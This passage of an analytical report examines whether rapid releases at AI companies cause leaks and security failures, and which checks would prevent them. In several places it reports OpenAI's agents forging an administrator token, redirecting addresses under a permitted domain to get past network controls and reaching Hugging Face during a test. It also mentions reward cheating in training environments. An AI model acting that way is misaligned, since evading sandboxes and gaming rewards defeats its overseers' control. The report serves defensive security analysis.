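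Greater AI adoption was associated with less stable software delivery in DORA's 2024 and 2025 research, according to a summary by Encore, which sells tools to software developers. In the 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in stability and a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput, roughly the rate at which teams get changes to users. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) again linked greater AI use to lower stability, but this time also to higher throughput. Teams had apparently learned to use AI to release more before they learned to make those releases dependable.

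The 2025 results draw on 5,000 survey respondents and more than 100 hours of interviews, according to the technology news site TechTarget. DORA reported them in standard deviations, a measure of how far a result lies from the average, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 percentages. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, described the improvement associated with AI use as real but not huge.

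DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. Darin Pope, a host of the podcast DevOps Paradox, sums it up in the podcast's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) as "AI without engineering excellence just scales your problems". On this reading, a team can speed up safely if it has good tests and clear procedures, but otherwise it makes its usual mistakes more often.

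More recent data from DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, also suggest instability. In the second quarter of 2026, many organisations' change failure rates rose or fell by three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX thinks AI amplified these swings but did not create them. The slowest-moving industries, including financial services, reported the highest software quality. This is consistent with the view that working faster lowers quality, but DX measured people's opinions of their own software, and engineers at a bank may judge quality by different standards from those at a start-up.

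Individual companies have reported much better results. *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) reports that the average engineer at the credit-card company Imprint merges four times as many pull requests as two years ago, and that over the latest half-year incidents fell by 42% and critical incidents by 78%. The post concludes that the idea of a trade-off between quality and speed was never useful. The figures show that output can rise while incidents fall, but they compare two years of growth in output with six months of change in incidents. A company whose incidents had risen would also have been less likely to publish such a post.

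A similar increase at Spotify, where monthly merged changes more than doubled, led the company to review its quality controls, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify made changes to its testing, its monitoring and its ability to reverse bad releases. These measures suit a streaming service, where most bad releases can be reversed.

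DORA's surveys depend on people's own accounts of their teams, and they show only that AI use and instability occur together. Teams that were already struggling may have adopted AI sooner. The surveys also count only failures that somebody had to repair. An exposed file that nobody notices doesn't raise a team's change failure rate, and Anthropic's open website storage would not have counted because no release caused it.

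### Projects that switched to faster releases

Older studies compared software projects before and after they began releasing faster. Most concern the Firefox web browser, which Mozilla moved to a six-week release cycle in 2011. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) summarises an early comparison, which found that the shorter cycle did not bring significantly more bugs. Developers fixed bugs faster after release, but users ran into them sooner after starting the program.

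Other results were less favorable to rapid releases. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) examined 72,114 Firefox issue reports and found that developers fixed problems faster under the rapid release cycle but took longer to integrate the fixes into a release. *Towards Release Strategy Optimization for Apps in Google Play* (2017) notes that developers also fixed a smaller share of the reported bugs. When the programming tool Eclipse went from yearly to quarterly releases, researchers saw no difference between bug fixing before a release and after it.

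Mozilla began releasing Firefox faster without an obvious loss of quality, which counts against the idea that faster releases must be worse. But the comparison with Claude Code is limited. Anthropic publishes new versions roughly thirty times as often as Mozilla did under its "rapid" cycle, and Firefox's source code was already public, so a source map could not have leaked it.

*Faster Releases, Fewer Risks* (Shafin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent study, looks at security directly. It covers 10,000 packages from Maven, a system for sharing Java software, with more than 203,000 releases and 1.7 million dependencies. Packages with faster releases relied on less outdated software and had fewer publicly known vulnerabilities in their dependencies.

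This is good evidence for one benefit of speed, since a project that releases often has more chances to adopt other people's fixes. It doesn't prove that speed caused the difference, because a well-staffed project may both release often and maintain its dependencies. The study also doesn't cover newly compromised packages, such as the infected versions of Axios, which reached OpenAI because a workflow updated too soon.

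Evidence on configuration changes is thinner and mostly concerns outages. In their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, Google's engineers estimated that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a live system. The figure is old and combines changes to code with changes to settings. It supports checking every change but provides little evidence about leaks, because a setting that exposes files seldom causes an outage.

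### Security flaws in AI-written code

AI agents write most of the code at Anthropic, so the effect of releasing faster also depends on how secure that code is. An early test of GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant that completes code as people type, found flaws in roughly 40% of its suggestions in situations where security mattered. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites that result as background and notes that later studies of programmers using AI partly contradicted one another.

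Current agents write far better programs than Copilot did then, but the security of their code has not kept up with its functionality. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, tested six leading agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task required working software but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether it was secure.

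The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%, so at least about two-thirds of its working programs failed a security test. The researchers also set each vulnerability in three forms: filling in one function, writing a file and building a whole project. The best agent passed all three for 12% of the vulnerabilities.

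The researchers chose tasks prone to known types of flaws, so these percentages don't describe ordinary code. The rate is lower in files collected from public projects. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools, which found at least one detectable flaw in 12.1% of them. Python files had the highest rate. Automated scanners miss some flaws, so the true share may be higher.

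The benchmark is still worrying for a company under pressure to release quickly, because a team that ships whatever passes its functional tests would have shipped most of those insecure programs. Companies can tell their agents to consider security and can scan the results, as Anthropic does, but the benchmark did not measure the effect of either precaution.

Existing code also affects what an agent writes next. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested this by giving agents the same tasks alongside different existing code. In 96 tasks, agents wrote the server side of an application next to other applications that were either secure or insecure. In another 20 pairs of tasks, they filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects, where the researchers had either left a safety check in similar code elsewhere or removed it. A typical check confirms that data will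 fit into the memory set aside for it.

In both experiments, the agents copied the insecure pattern into new code. Instructions could make this better or worse but did not prevent it. A shortcut one engineer took years ago may therefore turn up in dozens of new files within weeks. The same could plausibly happen with careless settings, though neither experiment tested those.

The same study partly supports Cherny. When the researchers asked agents to review or explain their own work, the agents often recognised the flaws and traced them to the surrounding code. An agent that misses a problem while writing may catch it while checking, so having Claude check the results is reasonable. But the check has to be a separate step that nobody skips to save time, and has to cover the finished package as well as the source code.

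### What the disclosed incidents can and cannot prove

A company's error rate is the number of errors it made divided by the number of chances it had to make them. Outsiders rarely know either number. They can't count the storage folders the company configured correctly, and they don't hear about the mistakes its staff found first.

Claude Code's packages are an exception, because anyone can download and inspect them. The changelog lists 385 versions from April 2025 to early September 2026, and one known release in that period exposed the source code, a rate of about 0.26%. But a single event is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 15,000 releases to one in 70, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a product released less often.

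The timing of the disclosures is also a poor guide. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted many searches and notifications, so incidents from as early as January became public between July and September 2026. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds, as Anthropic did with its fourth incident, looks worse than one that publishes nothing.

AI companies also attract more attention than most. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it had suddenly become famous, and the press is more likely to report a leak from Anthropic than one from an obscure accounting firm. This scrutiny can explain why the public hears about so many mistakes, but the mistakes were real.

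Apple and Google have had similar accidents in products that have little to do with the race between AI models. In November 2025 Apple launched a redesigned App Store website with source maps enabled, and a developer used them to save the site's front-end code, then posted it on GitHub. Apple is known for secrecy and releases major versions of its operating systems only once a year. In 2024 Google published internal documentation for its search engine on GitHub, apparently through an automated tool, and took weeks to remove it.

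Apple's case shows that a mature company can make almost the same mistake as Anthropic without releasing a new version every other day. Google's case shows the risk of trusting automation too much, since a program will publish the wrong material as reliably as the right material unless someone has programmed it to distinguish them. Two examples can't show that such accidents are equally common at slow and fast companies.

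Several other explanations fit at least some of the cases from earlier sections.

| Explanation | A case it fits | A case it does not explain well |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Irregular's 48 to 72 hours for each evaluation | xAI's first key, which worked for two months |
| Unsafe defaults | Anthropic's website files | OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a test continue |
| Rapid growth | DeepSeek's open database | Apple's source maps |
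| Complexity | OpenAI's shared research systems | An xAI employee putting a key on GitHub |

Unsafe defaults probably caused more of the accidental disclosures than haste did. They explain why the same error occurs at companies with very different schedules, and why a mistake can persist for weeks when nobody is in a hurry. The evidence for haste is stronger in the testing incidents, where Irregular's chief executive and messages from OpenAI's executives both point to time pressure.

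The explanations also overlap, because a company under competitive pressure hires quickly and adds new systems, and its new employees have to learn settings that earlier employees chose. Slowing down would reduce the number of times an unsafe default could cause harm, and changing the default would reduce the risk each time.

### When each view holds

Cherny's argument combines automation with speed, but the evidence for automation is much stronger. An automatic check of the finished package would have been just as useful to a team that released once a month. Releasing faster does not prevent packaging mistakes, because a source map can be included by accident in a small release as easily as in a large one.

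Cherny is mostly right about errors that a team can quickly reverse. Small releases make bugs easier to find, and extra approvals delay repairs. The same goes for leaks that a program can detect with a clear rule, such as "no source maps in the public package", provided the check runs before publication and can block it. A second human approval would add little, because the reviewer would probably read the proposed code without opening the package.

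Paz's vault makes more sense for rare, irreversible decisions that no simple rule covers, such as opening a test network to the internet or giving a contractor access to an unreleased model. These decisions depend on facts that may be scattered among several teams, and a few days' delay does little harm because they don't come up with every release. If one in fifty of Claude Code's releases changed how the team builds or packages the program, a week-long review of only those releases would cause a delay about once every ten weeks.

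Adding approvers would not have been enough when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July. Each approver would also have needed to know what other teams had seen in May and June, and to have time to ask questions.

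## Checks that stop the same error from happening again

When Anthropic withdrew the Claude Code package that exposed its source code in February 2025, it fixed only that release. To prevent the same error in later versions, it would have had to change its release process so that none of them could include a source map.

### Correcting one fault or removing its class

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file disrupted that traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed postmortem, but 17 days after the disruption, another setting cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

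Repairing the data file could not have prevented the second outage. Both faults did so much damage because Cloudflare sent changed settings to its whole network almost at once. Cloudflare then spent more than two quarters on repairs, including a system that releases settings gradually and restores the old version if something breaks. Engineers can add any new kind of setting to this system, so it can also protect against faults that have not happened yet.

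People often fix an immediate problem without addressing its cause. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, most of which had a reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses did just enough to continue working in response to 93% of the problems they met, and drew someone's attention to the cause in only 7% of their responses. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which helped her patients but didn't fix the supply problem.

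Seven of the nine nurses who discussed such workarounds said they found them gratifying. An engineer who deletes a stray file by hand and still ships on time may feel the same way, but nobody else learns that the build produced the file.

Software incidents often resemble earlier ones. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) compared cloud incidents with a company's past records and found a close match for 18.8%, a partial match for about 70%, and nothing similar for 10.7%. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, quote a Google colleague's remark that incidents rarely repeat but sometimes "rhyme". Anthropic's open website storage and its source map are an example, because in both cases the company apparently did not check what a stranger could download.

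*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) reports that 93.8% of recurring incidents at a Microsoft email service came back within 20 days. Monitoring a repair for three weeks would catch most repeats of that kind, but it would have ended a year before Claude Code's second leak.

A risky shortcut is especially hard to remove while nothing bad has come of it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" and used the space shuttle Challenger as her first example. *Out of this world* recounts that engineers knew about erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but accepted it because it had caused no immediate harm. In 1986 a seal failed and seven people died. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* describes a similar process in hospitals, where staff report a skipped safety procedure, no patient is harmed,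 and skipping it becomes normal.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its hacking test continue may be another example, since agents had been misusing the shared package service for weeks, but OpenAI has not said whether the responders knew about the earlier misuse. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's staff had grown used to skipping the manual step in Claude Code's release. An automatic check guards against this drift because it applies the same rule to every release, even after 300 without a problem.

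### A release gate for a public package

A release gate is a check that must pass before a release can go out. For a package like Claude Code's, it could work in five steps:

1. The release server builds the program in an empty folder and packs it into the archive that customers would download, without publishing it.
2. The gate opens the archive and compares every file name with a list of permitted files. Any extra or missing file stops the release.
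3. It searches the contents for source maps, including maps embedded in other files, and for credentials and confidential names.
4. It compares the archive's size with that of the previous version and stops the release if the difference exceeds a set limit.
5. It publishes the exact archive it has just checked, using a credential that no engineer's own computer holds.

If a step fails, or the gate itself crashes, nothing goes out.

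After the leak, InfoQ suggested three remedies: a rule excluding files that end in ".map", a list of permitted files, or a trial run of the packaging that someone inspects before publishing. The exclusion rule stops only the kind of file that somebody thought to forbid, and the trial run depends on a person carefully reading a list of files every day or two. A list of permitted files is stronger because it also keeps out files that nobody expected.

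Electron, a toolkit for building desktop apps, needed this protection in April 2026. VerteDinde (2026), in *build*, explains that the project had no list of permitted files, so npm packed everything in the folder. Two stray files got into public releases: a list of checksums and a log that npm had written into the folder before it finished packing. An engineer who inspected the folder beforehand could easily have missed the log. Adding a permitted list cut the package from 11 files to 9, and the list would have excluded the extra files wherever they came from.

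A list of permitted files can also contain mistakes. npm normally leaves out a few risky files, such as a file that may hold private settings, but an author can include them by naming them in the list. The list should therefore name individual files, and a second person should review every change to it.

This gate would probably have stopped version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. The source map would have failed the comparison with the permitted list. If an engineer had added it to the list, thinking that customers needed it, the search for source maps would still have caught it. If that search had been broken, the size check would probably have stopped the release, because the map was 59.8 megabytes. Nobody could have added the map in a later manual step, because the gate publishes the same archive it has checked.

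But if the source code could also be downloaded from Anthropic's cloud storage, as InfoQ and Axios reported, the gate would not have prevented that.

The gate will sometimes stop a good release, for example when a new feature needs a new file. The engineer then has to spend a few minutes updating the list. If this happens every week, reviewers may start approving the updates without reading them, so the gate needs the other checks too.

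Lunney and colleagues warn against relying only on a safeguard at the last step, since engineers can often remove the cause of an error earlier. Anthropic could have its build write source maps to a private folder, separate from the files for customers. A final check is still necessary because the finished package does not exist until the last step.

The gate also needs testing. Once a week, the release server could submit a dummy package containing a source map and confirm that the gate rejects it. If Anthropic did add a check after the 2025 leak, this test would have shown whether the check still worked a year later.

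### Checks for storage, credentials and networks

The same approach works for errors that have nothing to do with packages.

| Check | What goes in | What it tests | What happens on failure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private default with an outside probe | A list of the company's web addresses, storage folders and databases | Whether a stranger without a login can read private material | Access closes and the owner gets an alert | The list omits a forgotten system |
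| Credential scan | Code changes, packages and shared files | Whether they contain a password or key | The upload stops, and the company revokes any key already exposed | The scanner does not recognise a new kind of key |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | A request for access from one person or program | Whether that person or program needs the access now | The system refuses the request; credentials it does grant soon expire | The service that issues them has a flaw |
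| Connection test before an isolated evaluation | The exact machines and settings for that run | Whether they can reach anything outside | The run does not start | The test misses an indirect route |
| Gradual rollout | A new version or setting | Whether a small group of users or machines still works normally | The old version returns automatically | The harm is invisible or irreversible |
| Continuous testing of security rules | A list of rules that must always hold | Whether a program can break any of them today | Staff get an alert and restore a safe setting | Nobody wrote down the rule that matters |

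An outside probe needs a record of what the company means to publish. Anthropic's Mythos page probably counted as published inside the content management system, so a search for exposed drafts might have missed it. A better probe would compare everything a stranger can read with the pages the website links to. It should run from outside the company's network, because an office computer may have access that a stranger would not.

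Short-lived credentials limit the damage when other checks fail. If xAI's first leaked key had expired after a day, the two months in which nobody acted on GitGuardian's alert would have mattered much less. But however quickly credentials expire, they don't protect against a flaw in the service that renews them. In an incident described in OpenAI's technical report, agents used their ordinary shared credential to obtain a genuine renewal token, then submitted it with a forged administrator's token, and the package service returned a valid administrator's token.

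Connection tests should try to abuse the routes a network permits, as well as try to open ordinary web pages. Opening any public web page would have revealed the fault in Irregular's test networks, but it would have missed a gap that Alderson describes in one of OpenAI's. That network allowed connections to any address under the domain that Microsoft uses for cloud storage. An ordinary news site would have failed to load, wrongly suggesting that the network was sealed, but agents edited a file on their own machine so that an invented address under the permitted domain led wherever they wanted. Network controls should therefore also run outside the machine they restrict.

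Gradual rollout suits errors that cause visible trouble, but it does little to contain leaks. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors were the most common cause of failures reported by Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, although almost half of the reports gave no cause. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls rolling out settings gradually "invisible labor", because nobody notices the outages it prevents, and says it slows development too much to suit most small companies. Large AI developers can tolerate the delay.

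Continuous testing finds settings that were right when someone first checked them but have since changed. If a setting can change at any time and the company tests it once a month, a wrong setting will last about 15 days on average before a test catches it. With an hourly test, the average falls to 30 minutes. OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test its controls, along with tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch.

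### AI as a reviewer

AI reviewers are useful mainly because they can check so much code. Cloudflare turned the lessons from its outages into written rules, and AI reviewers now apply them to its entire codebase. One rule restricts a command that contributed to one of the outages. The command crashes a program when it receives an unexpected value. If a change seems to break a rule, a person must also review the change.

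Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both outages before the code was merged. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, but the rules also protect against later changes with the same flaws. Few human reviewers could remember every past lesson and apply it to every change.

AI reviewers need the right context. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, needed related code repositories to find the caching bug. AI code reviewers also can't see settings chosen in a website's control panel, such as whether an uploaded file is public. Companies can make more of these settings reviewable by storing them in files and sending each change through review. Anthropic already runs automated reviews of changes to its infrastructure code.

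False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes contain a dangerous setting, and an AI reviewer catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless changes. It will raise about 209 alarms, and only one in 23 will be real. People who check these alarms will soon expect them to be false. If the reviewer looks only at the 500 changes that affect security settings, and these include all 10 dangerous ones, it will raise about 19 alarms, and nearly half will be real.

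At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some model training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

A more serious danger is that the AI that writes the code and the AI that reviews it share blind spots. Suppose a reviewer normally misses 10% of errors. If half of all errors come from a false assumption that the author and reviewer share, the reviewer will miss all of those and 10% of the rest, or 55% in total. Anthropic saw something similar when it tried an AI monitor on the malicious-package run. The monitor flagged far more of Claude's actions once it could no longer read Claude's reasoning.

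Using a different model as the reviewer may help, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. It is safer to give the reviewer different evidence, such as the finished package or the result of a real connection attempt. When a simple program can check a rule exactly, an AI reviewer should supplement the program, not replace it. Alderson similarly argues that a patch for a known flaw has to work every time, because one that works 99.99% of the time still leaves a vulnerability.

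### Blameless review and unfinished repairs

A blameless review looks for the causes of an incident in the process and tools, not for someone to punish. Lunney and colleagues suggest asking whether a new employee, or a sleepy engineer at 4 a.m., could have made the same mistake, and why the system allowed it. Anthropic attributed both of its March 2026 leaks to human error. Reviewers who asked these questions would go on to examine the CMS that made uploads public by default and the manual step in Claude Code's release.

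The approach also encourages people to report their mistakes. An engineer who fears dismissal might delete a leaked key from a public page without telling the security team, and the key would still work for anyone who had copied it.

Blameless reviews that examine only the tools can miss important decisions. OpenAI's executives decided to keep testing on schedule after employees had raised concerns, and changing a network setting would not address that decision. A review can record who decided what, and what they knew at the time, without punishing anyone. OpenAI's technical report mostly omits this information.

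When two companies share responsibility for an error, a blameless approach can keep each from waiting for the other to fix it. After the incidents in Irregular's test networks, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

A review achieves little if nobody carries out its recommendations. Lunney and colleagues call this the most common failing in the thousands of postmortems they reviewed at Google. They recommend giving every corrective action an owner and wording it so that everyone can tell when it is finished. For example, they would replace an instruction to "make sure engineer checks" a database change with one to add an automatic check. Setting priorities helps but is not enough. High-priority actions at Google were finished sooner on average, but the unfinished ones had been open almost as long as unfinished low-priority actions.

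OpenAI's technical report lists automated security tests and a tool for stopping evaluations under the heading "Changes made", although OpenAI was still developing both. The heading could easily lead a reader to think that they were already in use.

Research on other organisations suggests that many corrective actions never happen:

- Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, asked managers at a Swedish university hospital about 254 recommendations. The managers had acted on 45% and not on 33%, and could not say what had happened to the other 22%. Turnover was part of the problem, as a new chief medical officer had looked at only 3 of 29 earlier investigations.
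- *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) examined 50 lessons in incident reports and found that only 29 had a specific action attached, although some actions may have been recorded elsewhere.
- Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Software Failures*, interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre and five at other organisations where failures can be very costly. Even there, learning from failures was informal, and the same failures came back. The engineers blamed lack of time, staff turnover and weak enforcement.

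The actions that organisations choose are often weak as well. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 4,579 recommendations from hospital investigations. More than a quarter were for training, and fewer than 7% counted as strong. Only 16 were for a forcing function, a design that prevents people from making the error. A release gate that blocks publication is a forcing function, but a double check by a second person is classed as a weak measure.

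There is little direct evidence for this ranking, however. None of the studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed reported fully on whether incidents recurred, so it is unclear how much these investigations improved safety. Preventing an error in a hospital may require new equipment or building work, while a software company can often do it with a short program and so has less reason to settle for more staff training.

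Anthropic could treat the source-map problem as solved once its gate rejects a test package containing a map. If a later test package gets through, the team should reopen the issue and find out what changed.

### Which checks would have helped

The judgements in the table were made with hindsight. They assume that each check covered the right system and that someone acted on the result. The last row is the least certain because OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw.

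| Incident | Would probably have prevented it | Would have shortened or limited it | Would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's source map, March 2026 | Release gate | Automatic inspection of the package right after publication | Gradual rollout |
| Anthropic's website files, March 2026 | Private default | Outside probe | Code review, by people or AI |
| DeepSeek's database, January 2025 | Private default with a required password | Outside probe for open ports | Credential scan of the source code |
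| xAI's first key, March 2025 | Credential scan before upload | Short-lived credentials | Another alert sent only to the employee |
| Google's keys, reported November 2025 | Testing whether old Maps keys could open Gemini | Outside probe using keys from Google's own web pages | Credential scan that treated Maps keys as harmless |
| Infected Axios package at OpenAI, March 2026 | Waiting period for new packages | Separate credentials for each product | Release gate that checked only the finished app's file list |
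| Irregular's open test networks, 2026 | Connection test before every run | Continuous testing during the runs | Permitted-file list for packages |
| OpenAI's models reaching Hugging Face, July 2026 | Possibly a supervised escape attempt before the restart | Continuous monitoring of outside connections | Simple connection test through the package service |

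## Who can slow or stop a release

A release gate protects a company only if the people waiting for the release cannot switch it off. Usually somebody can override the gate, with good reason, because it may break when customers need an urgent fix. The gate's value therefore depends on who may override it and on what grounds.

### Why people waive checks

Suppose a release check catches a serious mistake in one release out of a thousand, and skipping the check saves an hour. After 300 skipped checks, there is still a 74% chance that nothing has gone wrong. A manager who judges by experience will see 300 hours saved and conclude that the check is a formality.

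The person who decides whether to delay a release is often the one who would have to explain the delay. OpenAI's executives were in this position when they answered employees' safety concerns by pointing to the release schedule. Even a careful person can decide badly here, because a delay is certain to cause problems on a known date, whereas a leak is unlikely and another team may have to deal with it.

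A sensible rule lets people waive a check but makes doing so slightly awkward. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date has to agree, and the reason goes on record. The waiver expires after a day or two, because a temporary exception with no expiry date can easily become the default.

### Vetoes, named owners and boards

A company can give its security team a veto that only someone more senior can overrule, in writing. The nearest public example is at Anthropic, where the security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences in early April 2026. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

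Anthropic attributes the effort to the risk that well-resourced attackers would target its Mythos model, and to its growing use of AI agents and the pace of new infrastructure. It doesn't mention the two leaks of late March. The pause on features did not stop releases of Claude Code, and a release with only fixes can expose a source map as easily as one with a new feature. The effort also did not change Irregular's open networks.

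A veto over every release would probably not last, because product teams would find ways around it. It is better to reserve the veto for the rare, hard-to-reverse decisions that also justify extra approvals, including restarting a test after an incident.

Naming one person as the owner of each system takes fewer resources. The owner decides whether the system may run, and a deputy covers nights and holidays. Anthropic and Irregular each had reason to check the test networks, and neither did. With a named owner, at least one person would have known that the job was theirs. The owner also needs the authority to stop work and access to what other teams have seen. Without both, the owner is only someone to blame when things go wrong, which defeats the purpose of a blameless review.

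Boards are too slow to stop a faulty package, but they can set limits in advance and hear appeals when executives overrule the security team. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a model's launch over safety concerns. That power might not have helped in July 2026, because the models reached Hugging Face during a test, when nobody was proposing a launch. A board that wants to control this risk needs a say over dangerous tests as well as launches.

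### Error budgets

An error budget is an agreed limit on how much a service can fail before its team must stop releasing new features. Google's engineers popularised the idea as a way to keep services online. If a team promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The team can release as it likes until those minutes are used up, and then it ships only repairs until the service is back within its limit. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 would have used up several months of such a budget.

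The advantage is that product managers and engineers agree on the number before anyone has a launch to defend, and afterwards that number determines whether a release goes ahead.

This scheme doesn't apply directly to leaks, because a company can't accept 43 minutes of published source code. It can count near misses instead. If a release gate catches 95% of packaging mistakes, one gets through for every 19 it catches. Ten blocked releases in a quarter would then imply about 0.5 expected escaped mistakes, and four would imply about 0.2. A team could agree to stop adding features after the fourth blocked release and spend the time repairing its build. The same method works for storage, with a limit on how many hours per quarter an outside probe may find storage open.

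The release gate itself has to record the near misses that count against an error budget. If engineers report their own and a high number blocks their next feature, they will report fewer. Executives must also leave the limit alone when it becomes inconvenient, so somebody still needs the authority to enforce it.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it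 published the post on 18 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause covered only some aspects of training. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

OpenAI's second reason to slow down was its conclusion on 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model in development. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing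 cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

Under this pause, work resumed once it met a security requirement, so a team could shorten its wait only by making its workload safer. A fixed two-week break lacks this useful incentive because it ends whether or not anyone has fixed anything.

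Monitoring slows research too. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model being monitored, so if total capacity stays the same, researchers can do about 17% less. A team that is running late would be tempted to cut monitoring, so it matters that OpenAI requires it for its most capable models.

### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the dates as November to January and the main purposes as protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay.

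The same essay described several other measures, and press coverage sometimes conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release, but the quoted passages show separate decisions. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

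The company will also try out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

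| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Repairs to those environments | Each repaired environment passes a new review |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | For the largest run, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
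| OpenAI, from August 2026 | Work on Astra without stricter security | Work that met the requirements | The work moves to a secured environment |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Other research | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

The April freeze is the best documented of these. Anthropic had been producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, faster than its systems could vet them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards a model could earn by cheating. Stopping changes for a month let the checkers catch up with the backlog.

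Outsiders can't easily tell whether the November delay will achieve its purpose. Amodei wrote that Anthropic may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but he has not said publicly what would satisfy the company. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may be able to judge, because Anthropic has given them what it calls employee-like access.

### How much the delays are worth

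The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because other research continues while pretraining is on hold.

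The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model if Anthropic maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

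Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how little Anthropic had offered. He compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected, without evidence, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be presenting a natural gap as a pause. Another replied, also without evidence, that somebody inside would expose such a blatant deception.

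These estimates measure how long the world waits for more powerful AI, which is a poor measure of how much a delay improves security. A company can do a lot in six weeks to remove unnecessary access to model weights or test whether a network is really closed, and that work remains useful even if the next model arrives only three days late. The delay does very little for security if the company spends the time on other things.

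None of the November measures would have prevented the leaks of March 2026. The measures apply to models, whereas Anthropic's source code and draft posts leaked through a software package and a website.

### Commitments that changed near a deadline

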